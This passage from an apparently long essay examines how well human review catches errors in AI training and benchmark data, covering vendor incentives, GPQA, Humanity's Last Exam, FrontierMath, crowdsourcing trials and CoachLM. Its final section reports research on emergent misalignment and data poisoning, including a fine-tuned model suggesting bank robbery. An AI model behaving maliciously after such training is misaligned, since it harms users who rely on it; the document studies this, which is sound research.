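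The team's explanation is that editors had an incentive not to find problems that would require major changes. People who only wrote feedback could point out a large problem as easily as a small one. Deleting text is also easier than writing it, which would explain the shorter responses. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it, for example by paying editors for the time a repair takes. Some editors may have misunderstood the instructions or disagreed with the feedback.

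A reviewer who both finds and fixes faults, as in *NorEval* or *Aya Dataset*, has the same incentive, and it is harder to detect. In *HelpSteer3*, the team could compare each edit with written feedback and see when the editor had ignored it. If the same person does both jobs and says nothing about a serious fault, the dataset contains only an accepted example, with no record of the fault. If one person lists the faults before another repairs them, there is a record to check, but two people have to read each response.

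Contractors in the OpenAI study typically rated their own bug descriptions higher than other people later did, which also supports the Find-Fix-Verify rule against approving one's own edits.

### Review at commercial data vendors

Companies that recruit people to write and check examples for AI developers seldom publish their reviewers' error rates. Scale AI, for instance, recruited the annotators for the English-language part of *HelpSteer3*, but the details of the faulty edits come from its customer. Press reports provide some information about particular workers and projects but don't measure how often reviewers are wrong.

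One such report comes from Futurism, citing internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained. A Scale AI programme that was supposed to employ experts to train Google's models received many worthless submissions between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning that contributors had generated with a language model. Many of the people responsible were still paid. The report describes submissions, and reviewers may have removed much of the bad work before Google received the data. But rejection does little to discourage bad work if contributors are paid either way.

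*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI systems to do their old jobs, describes a project at the vendor Mercor. Several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal responses and detailed lists of what made a response ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for further review. One writer, given the pseudonym Katya, had worked for two days when the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Nobody had told her which company's model she was training or what the project was for. If reviewers have as little time and information, they can hardly learn a project's guidelines well or recognise a writer's recurring mistakes.

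Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering lawyers that rate to teach and grade models, while Katya first saw a listing for copywriting work that started at $45 an hour. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of workers' contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers low wages, time pressure, inadequate training and unclear standards for evaluating work, among other problems. These sources concern data workers in general, and none compares the accuracy of well-paid and badly paid reviewers.

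Few figures on reviewing come from inside AI companies. One is from the OpenAI study, in which more experienced staff checked random samples of the contractors' ratings of bug reviews. The median contractor had 14% of their tasks checked, so their other tasks, about six in seven, relied on one person's judgment. Paying those contractors more might have attracted people who knew more about the software, but it wouldn't necessarily have made them write longer reviews. If a reviewer earns the same for approving a response as for spending an hour repairing it, a higher rate per task doesn't remove the temptation to approve it.

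## Can a reviewer judge an example written by an expert?

Even a well-paid reviewer with plenty of time may not know enough to tell whether an expert's answer is right. Suppose a doctor writes a training example in which a user asks what a p-value of 0.03 means in a trial where patients on a new drug recovered faster than patients on a placebo. The response begins, "There is only a 3% chance that the drug doesn't work." This is a common mistake. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in only about 3% of trials.

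A reviewer who has never studied statistics would probably accept the response. A reviewer with doubts could spend an hour checking it and find web pages that repeat the mistake. If the doctor added three paragraphs of confident explanation, the reviewer might trust the response even more, because following someone else's reasoning is easier than noticing a false step in it.

Companies keep most expert-written fine-tuning data private, so the published error rates come from question sets used to test models. These rates don't apply to training data, because the creators deliberately looked for questions that models or non-experts got wrong. But reviewers of training data are in the same position as the reviewers of those questions, who had to judge specialists' work, often without the time to redo it. Training data may even be harder to review, since a test question needs only a correct final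 answer, while a training response also needs a sound explanation.

### Answering before reading the answer

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) deals with the problem by having reviewers answer each question themselves. Rein and colleagues had experts write questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Another expert in the field answered each question without seeing the writer's answer. The writer then revised the question, and a different expert answered the new version. Finally, skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted access to the web.

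*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives results for GPQA's 448 questions. Experts who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The non-experts did so 34% of the time, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. If we assume that people either know an answer or guess, their accuracy *a* depends on the share *k* that they know:

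$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

On this assumption, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. That is discouraging for reviewers working outside their own field. However, the writers tried to write questions that a web search couldn't answer, and the claims in much expert writing are easier to look up. The non-experts also had to find an answer, whereas a reviewer usually has one to check. Having an answer could help the reviewer know what to search for, but it could also mislead them if the writer's explanation is persuasive and wrong.

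The experts' accuracy rises from 65% to 74% after adjusting for mistakes they identified in retrospect. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* interprets these as flaws in the questions, but Rein and colleagues appear to mean the experts' own errors, which they recognised after seeing the writer's answer and explanation. On that reading, 74% is an estimate of the share of questions with an objectively correct answer. It counts a question if the expert reached the writer's answer independently, or missed it and could see why.

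This estimate could be wrong in either direction. If people either know the answer or guess, about 12 of the 65 percentage points would be lucky guesses, and some experts may have accepted a bad explanation and wrongly blamed themselves. But the other 26% surely includes sound questions that were too hard for the expert who tried them.

The best-known version, GPQA Diamond, contains only the 198 questions on which both experts gave the writer's answer and most non-experts didn't. A question with a wrong answer stays in the set only if both experts chose that answer too, so the rule should remove most errors. It also removes many good questions. If each expert had an independent 65% chance of answering correctly, both would be right on only 42% of the questions. A test can do without the other 58%, but a project that has paid specialists to write training examples may not be able to. Such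 a project also has no reason to drop examples that non-experts can answer.

### A filter that collects wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, used a more conventional review. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers cut more than 70,000 submissions to a public set of 2,700 questions, and later to 2,500, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

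Software removed the most questions by testing each one on several leading models. Only about 13,000 went on to human reviewers. The models had failed to answer these or, if they were multiple-choice, had done no better than chance. The reviewers all had a graduate degree in their field. In the first round, they gave the writers feedback and scored questions on a rubric, which included a score for questions that should be discarded. In the second round, reviewers and organisers approved or rejected the shortlisted questions.

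Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers didn't have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is enough to judge whether a question is clear and sufficiently advanced, but rarely enough to work through a graduate-level problem.

That was risky because the software filter is more likely to pass questions with wrong answers. When a model solves such a question correctly, its answer doesn't match the recorded one, so the question looks difficult. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had wrong answers, and all of them passed the filter. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The 5% is invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact figure. A company that pays experts for training prompts on which its current model fails would concentrate errors in the same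 way.

### How many of the answers are wrong?

Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of HLE's answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on a separate review by FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search scientific literature. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. It blamed the incentives that HLE gave its contributors, and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

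HLE's makers replied in a revised version of their paper. In another expert review, covering biology, chemistry and health questions, they had found a disagreement rate of 18%. The rate would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. By their account, the counting rule explains 7 of the 11 percentage points between their result and FutureHouse's. The other 4 could come from the choice of questions or from what each team accepted as evidence.

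Neither figure is exactly an error rate, because a dissenting expert can be wrong, as GPQA's experts often were, and a published paper can be wrong or out of date. But even the lowest estimate means that roughly one answer in seven failed to convince qualified people after two rounds of review.

The largest recheck of HLE is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately for all 2,500 items. Several models also made eight attempts at each question, and the team compared their answers with the recorded one. In-house experts then reviewed this evidence and approved 668 questions (27%) without changes.

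If a question looked repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, first to the question, then to the solution, and then to the answer. The in-house experts chose one proposal or combined them, keeping changes as small as possible and preserving what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The other 689 (28%) remain in the dataset as "uncertain", with notes on why nobody could settle them and what kind of specialist might.

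Many of the 73% of HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues revised or classed as uncertain probably had correct answers from the start. The team's 19 categories of fault include unnecessary steps in a solution and notation errors, and many uncertain questions may be fine. The Scale Labs leaderboard provides a rough check. Its best model matches 54.8% of HLE's recorded answers, about twice the share of questions that the team approved unchanged. The model may have memorised some wrong answers, since the questions are public, but it's unlikely to have matched hundreds of them.

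Model scores on the repaired questions support the same conclusion. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original question or answer was wrong. If their scores on other questions stayed the same, the faulty ones made up roughly a sixth to a third of the total. However, the team used models to help find and repair errors. Changing an answer to one that models already give will raise their scores even if the new answer is wrong.

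The distinction between a bad answer and a bad explanation matters more for training data than for a test. Ten of the 19 categories cover faults in the worked solution, such as circular reasoning and false claims stated with unjustified certainty. On a test, these faults don't affect a model's score if the final answer is right, but a model fine-tuned on the solution would learn to imitate them.

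### From HLE to HLE-Diamond

HLE's makers spent a year cleaning up a separate version, HLE-Rolling, using internal checks and outside experts' feedback, and the Center for AI Safety released an edition on 17 September 2026. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back. Scale Labs expects researchers to move to HLE-Rolling once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which wrong answers in the benchmark keep scores from rising.

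HLE-Diamond is a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions instead of 2,500. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index of model capabilities.

The smaller set of 1,000 questions is small enough to exclude every doubtful one, since even the strict Alibaba team eventually certified 1,811. But its size doesn't show how many errors remain, and a model's score may change because the mix of questions is different. To find out whether the refinement worked, experts would have to answer a random sample of the 1,000 questions without seeing the recorded answers.

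### Errors in research-level mathematics

Expert review should be more dependable in mathematics than in biology, because a mathematical problem usually has one right answer. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, at first corrected problems one at a time. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections to the hardest tier in January 2026. One problem had a faulty statement. The other was sound, but models had lost marks for correct solutions because of a fault in the grading software.

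A systematic check found far more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would examine them thoroughly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. This means 42% of the original 350 problems contained errors.

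This is more than the review had flagged in May. People may have found errors that the AI-assisted review missed, or the final count may include errors that weren't fatal. The hardest problems were no more likely than the others to contain errors, but they were less likely to survive:

| Tier | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
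| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Epoch AI removed 4% of the faulty problems in the lower tiers, but 37% of those in Tier 4. With seven removals this is weak evidence, but it makes sense that a problem that takes days to solve is also hard to repair. Reviewers of expert-written training data could face the same difficulty. They may notice that a long legal or mathematical argument has gone wrong without being able to fix it, and would then have to return it to the writer or discard it.

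### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

None of these projects ran the same review with and without a particular safeguard. Their results show only what happened when a project used one, which is stronger evidence than a recommendation but weaker than a controlled test.

**A blind attempt** has the best support. GPQA tested it by measuring how often experts reached the writer's answer. Nobody compared these experts with others who saw the answer first, so the benefit of hiding it is unmeasured. For a long response, a full blind attempt would take about as much work as writing the example. One suggestion, not a tested method, is for the reviewer to write down only the conclusion, such as a diagnosis or the meaning of a p-value, before opening the response. This would expose the error in the doctor's example if the reviewer knew any statistics.

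**Matching reviewers to the subject** also has some support from measurements. GPQA's experts were nearly twice as accurate as its non-experts, though they were answering questions rather than reviewing answers. Some contractors in OpenAI's study of critics missed bugs because they didn't know the software involved. Practice with a project's criteria can bring reviewers' ratings closer to those of experts, as it did for most of the clinical trainees, but it doesn't replace knowledge of the subject.

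GPQA compared people from different fields, such as physics and biology, so it didn't test the recommendation to match reviewers by subfield, for example by having a statistician rather than another doctor review the p-value. HLE's reviewers had degrees in the relevant field and still let many errors through, perhaps because a field like chemistry is too broad or because they had so little time. The "uncertain" label in *HLE-Verified* is a simple way to improve matching, because reviewers can name the specialist they need instead of guessing or discarding the example.

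Requiring writers to **cite sources** is also a recommendation. FutureHouse showed that searching the literature can reveal doubtful answers after publication, but it didn't test whether this requirement prevents them. A citation saves the reviewer time and makes an invented fact easier to catch. It doesn't help if the source is wrong or the reviewer can't understand it. For example, the doctor could easily cite an article that misdefines the p-value.

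Test makers also have a reason to avoid answers that are easy to look up. In April 2025, HLE's organisers checked every question that a model could answer with a search tool but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. These may have been the easiest answers for a reviewer to verify. Training examples don't need such a rule, so their reviewers should be able to rely on sources more than HLE's could.

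**Payment for errors found** has been tried in practice, but not in a controlled trial. Scale AI offered rewards to people who reported major errors in HLE. The programme ended on 21 March 2025, and the organisers removed every error that participants had correctly identified. Zhai and colleagues still found many faults in the 2,500 questions that remained. The rewards led to some corrections, but there's no way to tell how many people would have reported the errors without payment.

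The size of the reward matters, because an outsider earns nothing for checking a sound question. Suppose a proper check takes two hours, the reviewer's time is worth $50 an hour, and the reviewer spots 60% of errors. If 15% of questions are wrong, about 9% of checks find an error, so the reward must be about $1,100 to cover the time. If only 1% are wrong, the reward must be almost $17,000.

Paying reviewers only for the errors they find therefore becomes impractical as a dataset improves. An hourly wage with a bonus for confirmed errors would avoid this problem. The project could also plant a few errors in each batch, so that a careful reviewer has a realistic chance of a bonus even when the writers made no mistakes.

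## Does review improve the dataset and the models trained on it?

Review can improve a dataset without changing the model trained on it, so the two effects need separate tests. Suppose reviewers correct 100 wrong dates among 50,000 examples. The dataset is now more accurate, but a model that already learned the right dates in pretraining may give the same answers with or without the corrections.

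The effect of review on the dataset is easier to test than its effect on models, because people can compare examples that went through different review procedures. (Aya's approval ratios compare different sources of data instead.) To test the effect on a model, researchers have to train at least two models on data that differs only in whether anyone reviewed it. This is expensive, and few teams have done anything close to it.

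### A randomised trial of feedback to writers

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned each Mechanical Turk worker to one of four protocols. Workers read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it, each with four possible answers. In the baseline protocol, they only wrote questions. In the justification protocol, they also explained in one to three sentences how to reach the right answer and what made the question challenging.

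The other two protocols began with a tutorial and three practice rounds. After each round, the writers received feedback and only the best 80% could continue. In one protocol, experts gave all the feedback. In the other, experts assessed the first round and the best 20% of the writers assessed the later ones.

The assessors judged whether a question had one clear answer, how closely someone would have to read the passage, how creative the question was, and whether the wrong answers were tempting. Writers learned how their scores compared with the average and which of their questions had done best and worst. Of the 150 people who finished the tutorial, only 20% reached the final round and wrote questions for the datasets.

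Each protocol produced about 1,500 questions. Other workers answered them, and the researchers collected ten answers each for about 500 questions per protocol. They used some of these answers to establish the right choice and the rest to estimate how often people find it. Two language models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, then answered the same questions. If people do much better than a model, the questions are probably hard but fair. The table covers the questions with unanimous answers.

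| Protocol | Cost per question | Human accuracy | RoBERTa's gap to humans (points) | UnifiedQA's gap to humans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 99.1% | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Justification | $2.00 | 98.7% | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 98.6% | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 99.3% | 13.9 | 6.7 |

With expert feedback, both gaps were about twice as large as at baseline. Justifications didn't help, perhaps because many workers put no effort into them. In a sample of 100 justifications, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial.

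Crowd feedback cost the most but had mixed results. Experts agreed fairly well when they assessed questions (alpha of 0.65), but crowd workers agreed much less (0.33), so writers may have received contradictory advice. Questions in the crowd protocol also became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, the only point at which experts gave the feedback. The costs are calculated as if all practice questions were discarded. Including the experts' time would raise the cost of the expert protocol to $4.23.

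This trial tested feedback to writers rather than having reviewers edit or discard finished examples. It also eliminated writers over several rounds, so those who remained may have been better writers from the start, and the trial can't separate that from the effect of feedback.

Expert feedback made the questions harder, but there is no sign that it reduced the share of broken ones. Before the analysis, the researchers discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most people considered invalid. Judging by their counts, they removed about 5.1% of the questions written after expert feedback and 4.2% of the baseline questions. Generic questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", were also more common with expert feedback, at 15% compared with 3% in the baseline.

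The expert-feedback questions were clearly better on another measure. When the researchers gave RoBERTa the passage and the four answers but withheld the question, it still chose correctly 69.9% of the time on the baseline data, which means the answers themselves often gave the solution away. On the expert-feedback data, its accuracy fell to 52.0%.

The doubled gap also depends on leaving out disputed questions. Answers were unanimous for 71% of the baseline sample but only 58% of the expert-feedback sample. With all questions included, UnifiedQA's gap was 3.3 points at baseline and 3.0 with expert feedback, so the advantage disappears for that model. Some of the added difficulty was probably ambiguity, which is difficult for people too. Both models also date from around 2020. A current model might answer nearly all of these questions correctly, in which case a new trial would need harder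 material to show a difference.

Nangia and colleagues then tested whether the harder questions made better training data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset and evaluated it on the other three. On the expert-feedback questions, models scored between 80.6% and 81.7%, whichever dataset they had trained on. On the baseline questions, models scored 87.8% when trained on the expert-feedback data, 88.2% with the justification data and 87.4% with the crowd-feedback data. No protocol clearly produced a better training set, though the researchers caution that 1,500 questions may be too few to reveal a difference.

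### Editing crowdsourced translations

Translation tests editing more directly, because researchers can compare the edited text with professional translations. Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011), in *Crowdsourcing Translation*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to translate 1,792 Urdu sentences into English, with four different people translating each sentence. Workers in the United States then edited the translations to make them more fluent, producing ten edited versions per sentence.

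The researchers measured how similar translations were to four existing professional translations of each sentence. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how many short sequences of words two translations share. Professional translators scored 42.4 on average when compared with one another. The unedited crowd translations averaged 28.1, barely above the 26.9 of a machine translation system of the time.

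Software then chose the best version of each sentence, using clues such as the fluency of the English, other workers' rankings and the translator's record. The result scored 38.0 when the software could choose only among the four unedited translations, and 39.1 when it could also choose edited versions. Selection therefore accounted for nearly 10 points of the improvement and editing for 1.1. With simpler selection methods, editing added between 0 and 0.6 points. Editing only the translation that workers had ranked highest gave a score of 38.7, achieving most of the gain from editing with far fewer edits.

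Yan, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, reanalysed the same translations to find out why editing had helped so little. The editors couldn't read Urdu, but many of their changes were good. In one sentence, a translator wrote that Taliban pamphlets "had been read in the announcements" in mosques. An editor changed this to say they were read out on loudspeakers, which matches the professional translation. The editor had inferred the meaning from clumsy English, and could just as easily have inferred something false.

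The editors' results varied greatly. Yan and colleagues sorted editors into five groups by how much closer their changes brought the text to the professional versions. The best group improved translations of every quality, especially poor ones, while the worst group moved translations further from the professional versions. Some of this difference must be luck, since the researchers sorted editors by the same results they then reported, and the average editor had edited only 56 sentences.

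A perfect selector, able to compare every version with the professional translations, would have scored 44.9 without edits and 48.4 with them. Some edits were good, but a project without professional translations had to separate them from the bad ones. Yan and colleagues built a selection method that also considered which translators and editors had worked on the same sentences, and it scored 38.9 without edits and 41.4 with them. Part of this gain may come from the extra information about who worked with whom rather than from better text.

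BLEU scores a translation by how closely it resembles professional English, so a translation can gain points for fluency and still be wrong. Neither paper trained a translation system on the edited and unedited versions. Zaidan and Callison-Burch explicitly left open how much quality matters for training.

### What happened when experts revised Alpaca

*CoachLM* includes a training comparison, but it concerns human revision of a model's work, because the Alpaca dataset is machine-written. Liu and colleagues' language experts revised 2,301 of the roughly 4,900 pairs they hadn't excluded (47%), and changed the prompt in 1,079 cases. The whole job took 129 person-days.

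Most of the revisions added detail or improved the writing rather than correcting errors. The main change was to add explanations, background or reasoning in 44% of the responses, to make the text more fluent, relevant or logical in 25%, and to adjust layout or tone in 23%. Only 6.7%, or roughly 150 responses, mainly needed a factual mistake, miscalculation or lapse of common sense corrected. The experts had to keep revising until a pair scored at least 95 out of 100, which a correct but plain response couldn't reach.

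Liu and colleagues put the revised pairs back with the other 50,000 or so and fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the combined dataset. The revisions changed about 4% of it. They also trained a language model, CoachLM, to imitate the experts' revisions, used it to revise nearly the whole dataset, and fine-tuned another LLaMA model on the result. A separate model, PandaLM, compared each fine-tuned model's answers with reference answers. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

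| Test set | Prompts | Original Alpaca | With experts' revisions | Revised by CoachLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoachLM150 | 150 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| PandaLM170 | 170 | 62.6% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna80 | 80 | 38.8% | 42.5% | 46.9% |
| Self-Instruct252 | 252 | 53.8% | 55.0% | 76.0% |

The experts' revisions improved the win rate on all four test sets, by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points. The paper gives the average improvement as 8.4%, but this is a relative figure that combines three ways of counting ties. The model gained the equivalent of about 17 wins on 652 prompts. If the two models' results were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of around five percentage points on that many prompts. Both models were given the same prompts, which should narrow that range. Another version of Alpaca, cleaned by simple rules, did worse than the original on two of the test sets but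 gained 3.1 points on Vicuna80, nearly as much as the version with the experts' revisions.

On CoachLM150, the win rate rose steadily as the team added more of the experts' revisions, by about three points per thousand. This is better evidence because a steady rise is harder to explain by luck. The researchers extrapolate that about 7,300 human revisions would match CoachLM's result, but that is far more than the 2,301 they had.

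The dataset that CoachLM revised produced much larger gains, and both people and software rated its quality. ChatGPT's average rating of the responses rose from 3.95 to 4.31 out of 5. The share rated above 4.5 rose from 17.7% to 78.9%, which looks far more impressive than the change in the average because so many responses crossed the cut-off. Three human experts rated 150 pairs without knowing which version they were reading, and their average score for the responses rose from 71.2 to 75.0 out of 100.

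These ratings don't show whether the responses became more accurate. CoachLM lengthened them from 44 words to 143 on average, and a judge that prefers fuller answers would rate them higher even if every error remained. One evaluator saw CoachLM expand on an invented claim as if it were true. Human experts also preferred the answers of the model trained on CoachLM's revisions, scoring them 64.3 against 58.6 for the original Alpaca model, so PandaLM's scoring preferences can't fully explain the higher ratings. But nobody tested a version in which the experts corrected errors and left length and tone unchanged.

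### Selecting examples or revising them

A flawed example can be discarded or edited. *From Selection to Refinement* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic versions of both approaches, using Alpaca again and also Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples that people wrote. Selection methods chose a subset of the examples without changing the text, while revision methods used a language model to rewrite them. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on each resulting dataset and averaged its scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

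| Training data | Average score, Alpaca | Average score, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| All examples, unchanged | 54.3 | 55.7 |
| Five selection methods | 53.9 to 58.5 | 54.0 to 56.7 |
| Revision by CoachLM | 54.0 | 55.5 |
| Revision by DoAug | 40.0 | 46.6 |
| Revision and expansion by WizardLM | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Hu and colleagues' combined method | 61.0 | 60.4 |

On the machine-written Alpaca data, four of the five selection methods beat the full dataset by three to four points, but on the human-written Dolly data only two did, by 0.6 and 1.1 points. The other three did worse than the full dataset. Two of the three existing revision methods also failed to improve on the original Dolly. The human-written examples may have had fewer faults to begin with, or Dolly may have been too small for so many examples to be removed. Results from Alpaca evidently don't hold for human-written data.

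Hu and colleagues' own method, which keeps some examples and revises others, scored best. A model answers a prompt, compares its answer with the recorded one, identifies problems and rewrites the prompt. The method then checks whether the new prompt works better and adjusts the response to fit it. For example, Alpaca contains a question about the probability of "getting a heads" in three coin flips, with the answer 50%. The revised prompt asks for the probability of at least one head, and the revised response counts the eight possible outcomes and gets 7/8.

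Three people with computer science backgrounds compared the original and revised versions of 200 examples from each dataset. By majority vote, the revised version was better in 157 of the Alpaca examples and worse in 14. For Dolly, it was better in 166 and worse in 8. In this case, the model also improved.

The averages hide some damage. Judging by the average score, CoachLM appears to have had no effect on Alpaca, but the coding score fell from 48.2 to 15.2 while the mathematics score rose from 44.5 to 69.5. Without the coding test, the average would have risen from 55.4 to 60.5 on Alpaca and from 58.7 to 60.4 on Dolly. Hu and colleagues saw a similar drop in coding scores when they left out the step that fits the response to the rewritten prompt. Human reviewers who clarify a prompt also have to reread the response, because a response that was right for the old prompt may be wrong for the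 new one.

Three rounds of refinement gave the highest average on Alpaca. Four or five rounds gave lower averages, which the researchers blame on excessive editing.

The gains are hard to attribute to better data because the main comparison lacks two baselines. It doesn't include scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before the extra fine-tuning, though that model had already learned to follow instructions, or for the model trained on a random subset of each dataset. A small selection might do well partly because it disturbs a capable model less than 52,000 examples do. Most of the improvement on Alpaca came from the mathematics test, where the model trained on the unchanged data did unusually badly.

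### LIMA and the missing comparison

The belief that a few excellent examples are enough comes largely from LIMA, a 2023 model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* generalizes its result to the principle that 1,000 carefully curated examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), LIMA started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning or a model of people's preferences.

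LIMA was influential because it suggested that a strong pretrained model needs little instruction tuning. But comparing a small curated dataset with a large noisy one doesn't isolate the effect of review, because the two can also differ in who wrote the responses, which topics they cover, how long they are and how consistent their style is. To measure what review added, researchers would need LIMA's 1,000 examples as they were before review. They would also need 1,000 random examples from the larger dataset, to test whether a small number is enough regardless of quality.

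We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares a model trained on original human-written examples with one trained on the same examples after human review. *CoachLM* uses human revisions of machine-written text, while the Dolly experiments use a language model to revise human-written text.

*WikiIns*, from 2023, comes closest to answering this question, but its reviewers discarded about 70% of their raw material from Wikipedia. Review would probably help less when writers follow a project's guidelines, because reviewers should have much less to remove.

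A developer that saves its writers' first drafts already has most of what it needs to test whether review improves its models. It could train one model on the first drafts, one on the edited versions of all the drafts, and one on only the edited versions that reviewers kept. Comparing the last two would show whether discarding examples helps beyond editing them. Some companies may have done this privately.

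### How much defective data can a model tolerate?

Another approach is to add errors on purpose and see how many it takes to make the model worse. If a model performs about as well with many bad examples in its training data, removing a few can't improve it much.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write thousands of questions on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect responses. The obviously incorrect advice was often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on this data and looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow subject makes a model behave maliciously in others. For instance, after training on bad car advice, one model answered a request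 for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

The team then mixed correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice examples were subtly incorrect, or once 75% of the computer code examples were insecure. Subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice, and reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. Part of the difference in misalignment may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which weren't counted as misaligned.

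These thresholds are far above the error rates that projects usually report, which had a median of 6% in Klie and colleagues' survey. If review caught half of those errors and discarded no sound examples, the rate would fall to about 3%, and this test would probably detect no difference between the reviewed and unreviewed datasets. In the OpenAI mixtures, the misalignment score was still zero when 5% of the examples were wrong. But a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" had already increased, so the model had started to change before the effect was visible in its answers.

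But bad data can harm a model without making it malicious. For example, a handful of examples could teach it the wrong dose of a drug. Wang and colleagues also warn that 25% isn't a lower limit, since earlier work on deliberate poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites an experiment in which a small set of carefully chosen harmful examples seriously weakened a model's safeguards. The harm can therefore depend more on which examples are defective than on how many there are.

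Further training on fewer than 200 correct examples almost eliminated the misalignment that 6,000 examples of insecure code had caused, even when the correct examples were about health instead of code. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize checking the data they use near the end of training.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tried to measure accuracy as well as misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples correct. In finance, health and law, accuracy rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off.

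The paper contradicts itself on the range that matters most for review, 10–25% incorrect data. The abstract says this much incorrect data dramatically reduces performance, while the results section calls the effect insignificant. The point labeled 100% correct in the graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so a drop between that point and 90% correct could come from the errors or from the fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and has an interest in the conclusion that quality is essential. The experiment supports the modest claim that mostly wrong data hurts performance, but it can't show how much performance drops when only 10% of the data is wrong.

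Errors in training examples can matter less than style. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, comparing correct solutions written by people with solutions written by a larger model. It controlled how many of the model-written solutions had serious errors, such as invented formulas, and ended in wrong answers. Training on the model-written solutions gave better results than training on the human-written ones, even when 25% of the model-written solutions were flawed.

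The model-written solutions were easier for the small model to predict even before training, which suggests that they resembled its own output. A flawed solution may also contain many correct steps before the first error. If a familiar style helps this much, it could explain some of CoachLM's advantage over the human experts, since its revisions also came from a language model, but nobody has tested this. The results are for a small model on problems with definite answers, so they don't show that a project can ignore errors in medical advice.

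All these defective examples came from models, and human mistakes may have different effects. When a researcher asks a model to be wrong, every bad response reflects the same intention to mislead. A writer who misplaces a decimal point does so by accident, and the next writer's mistake will be unrelated. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found some support for this difference in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for the ones most closely associated with misaligned behaviour and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic prompt-response pairs based on the same content did.

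The synthetic pairs differed from the documents in format as well as authorship. A prompt-response pair shows an assistant how to respond, which a story about a villain doesn't do. Vetter and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover bad responses written by humans, which have the riskier format but aren't synthetic.

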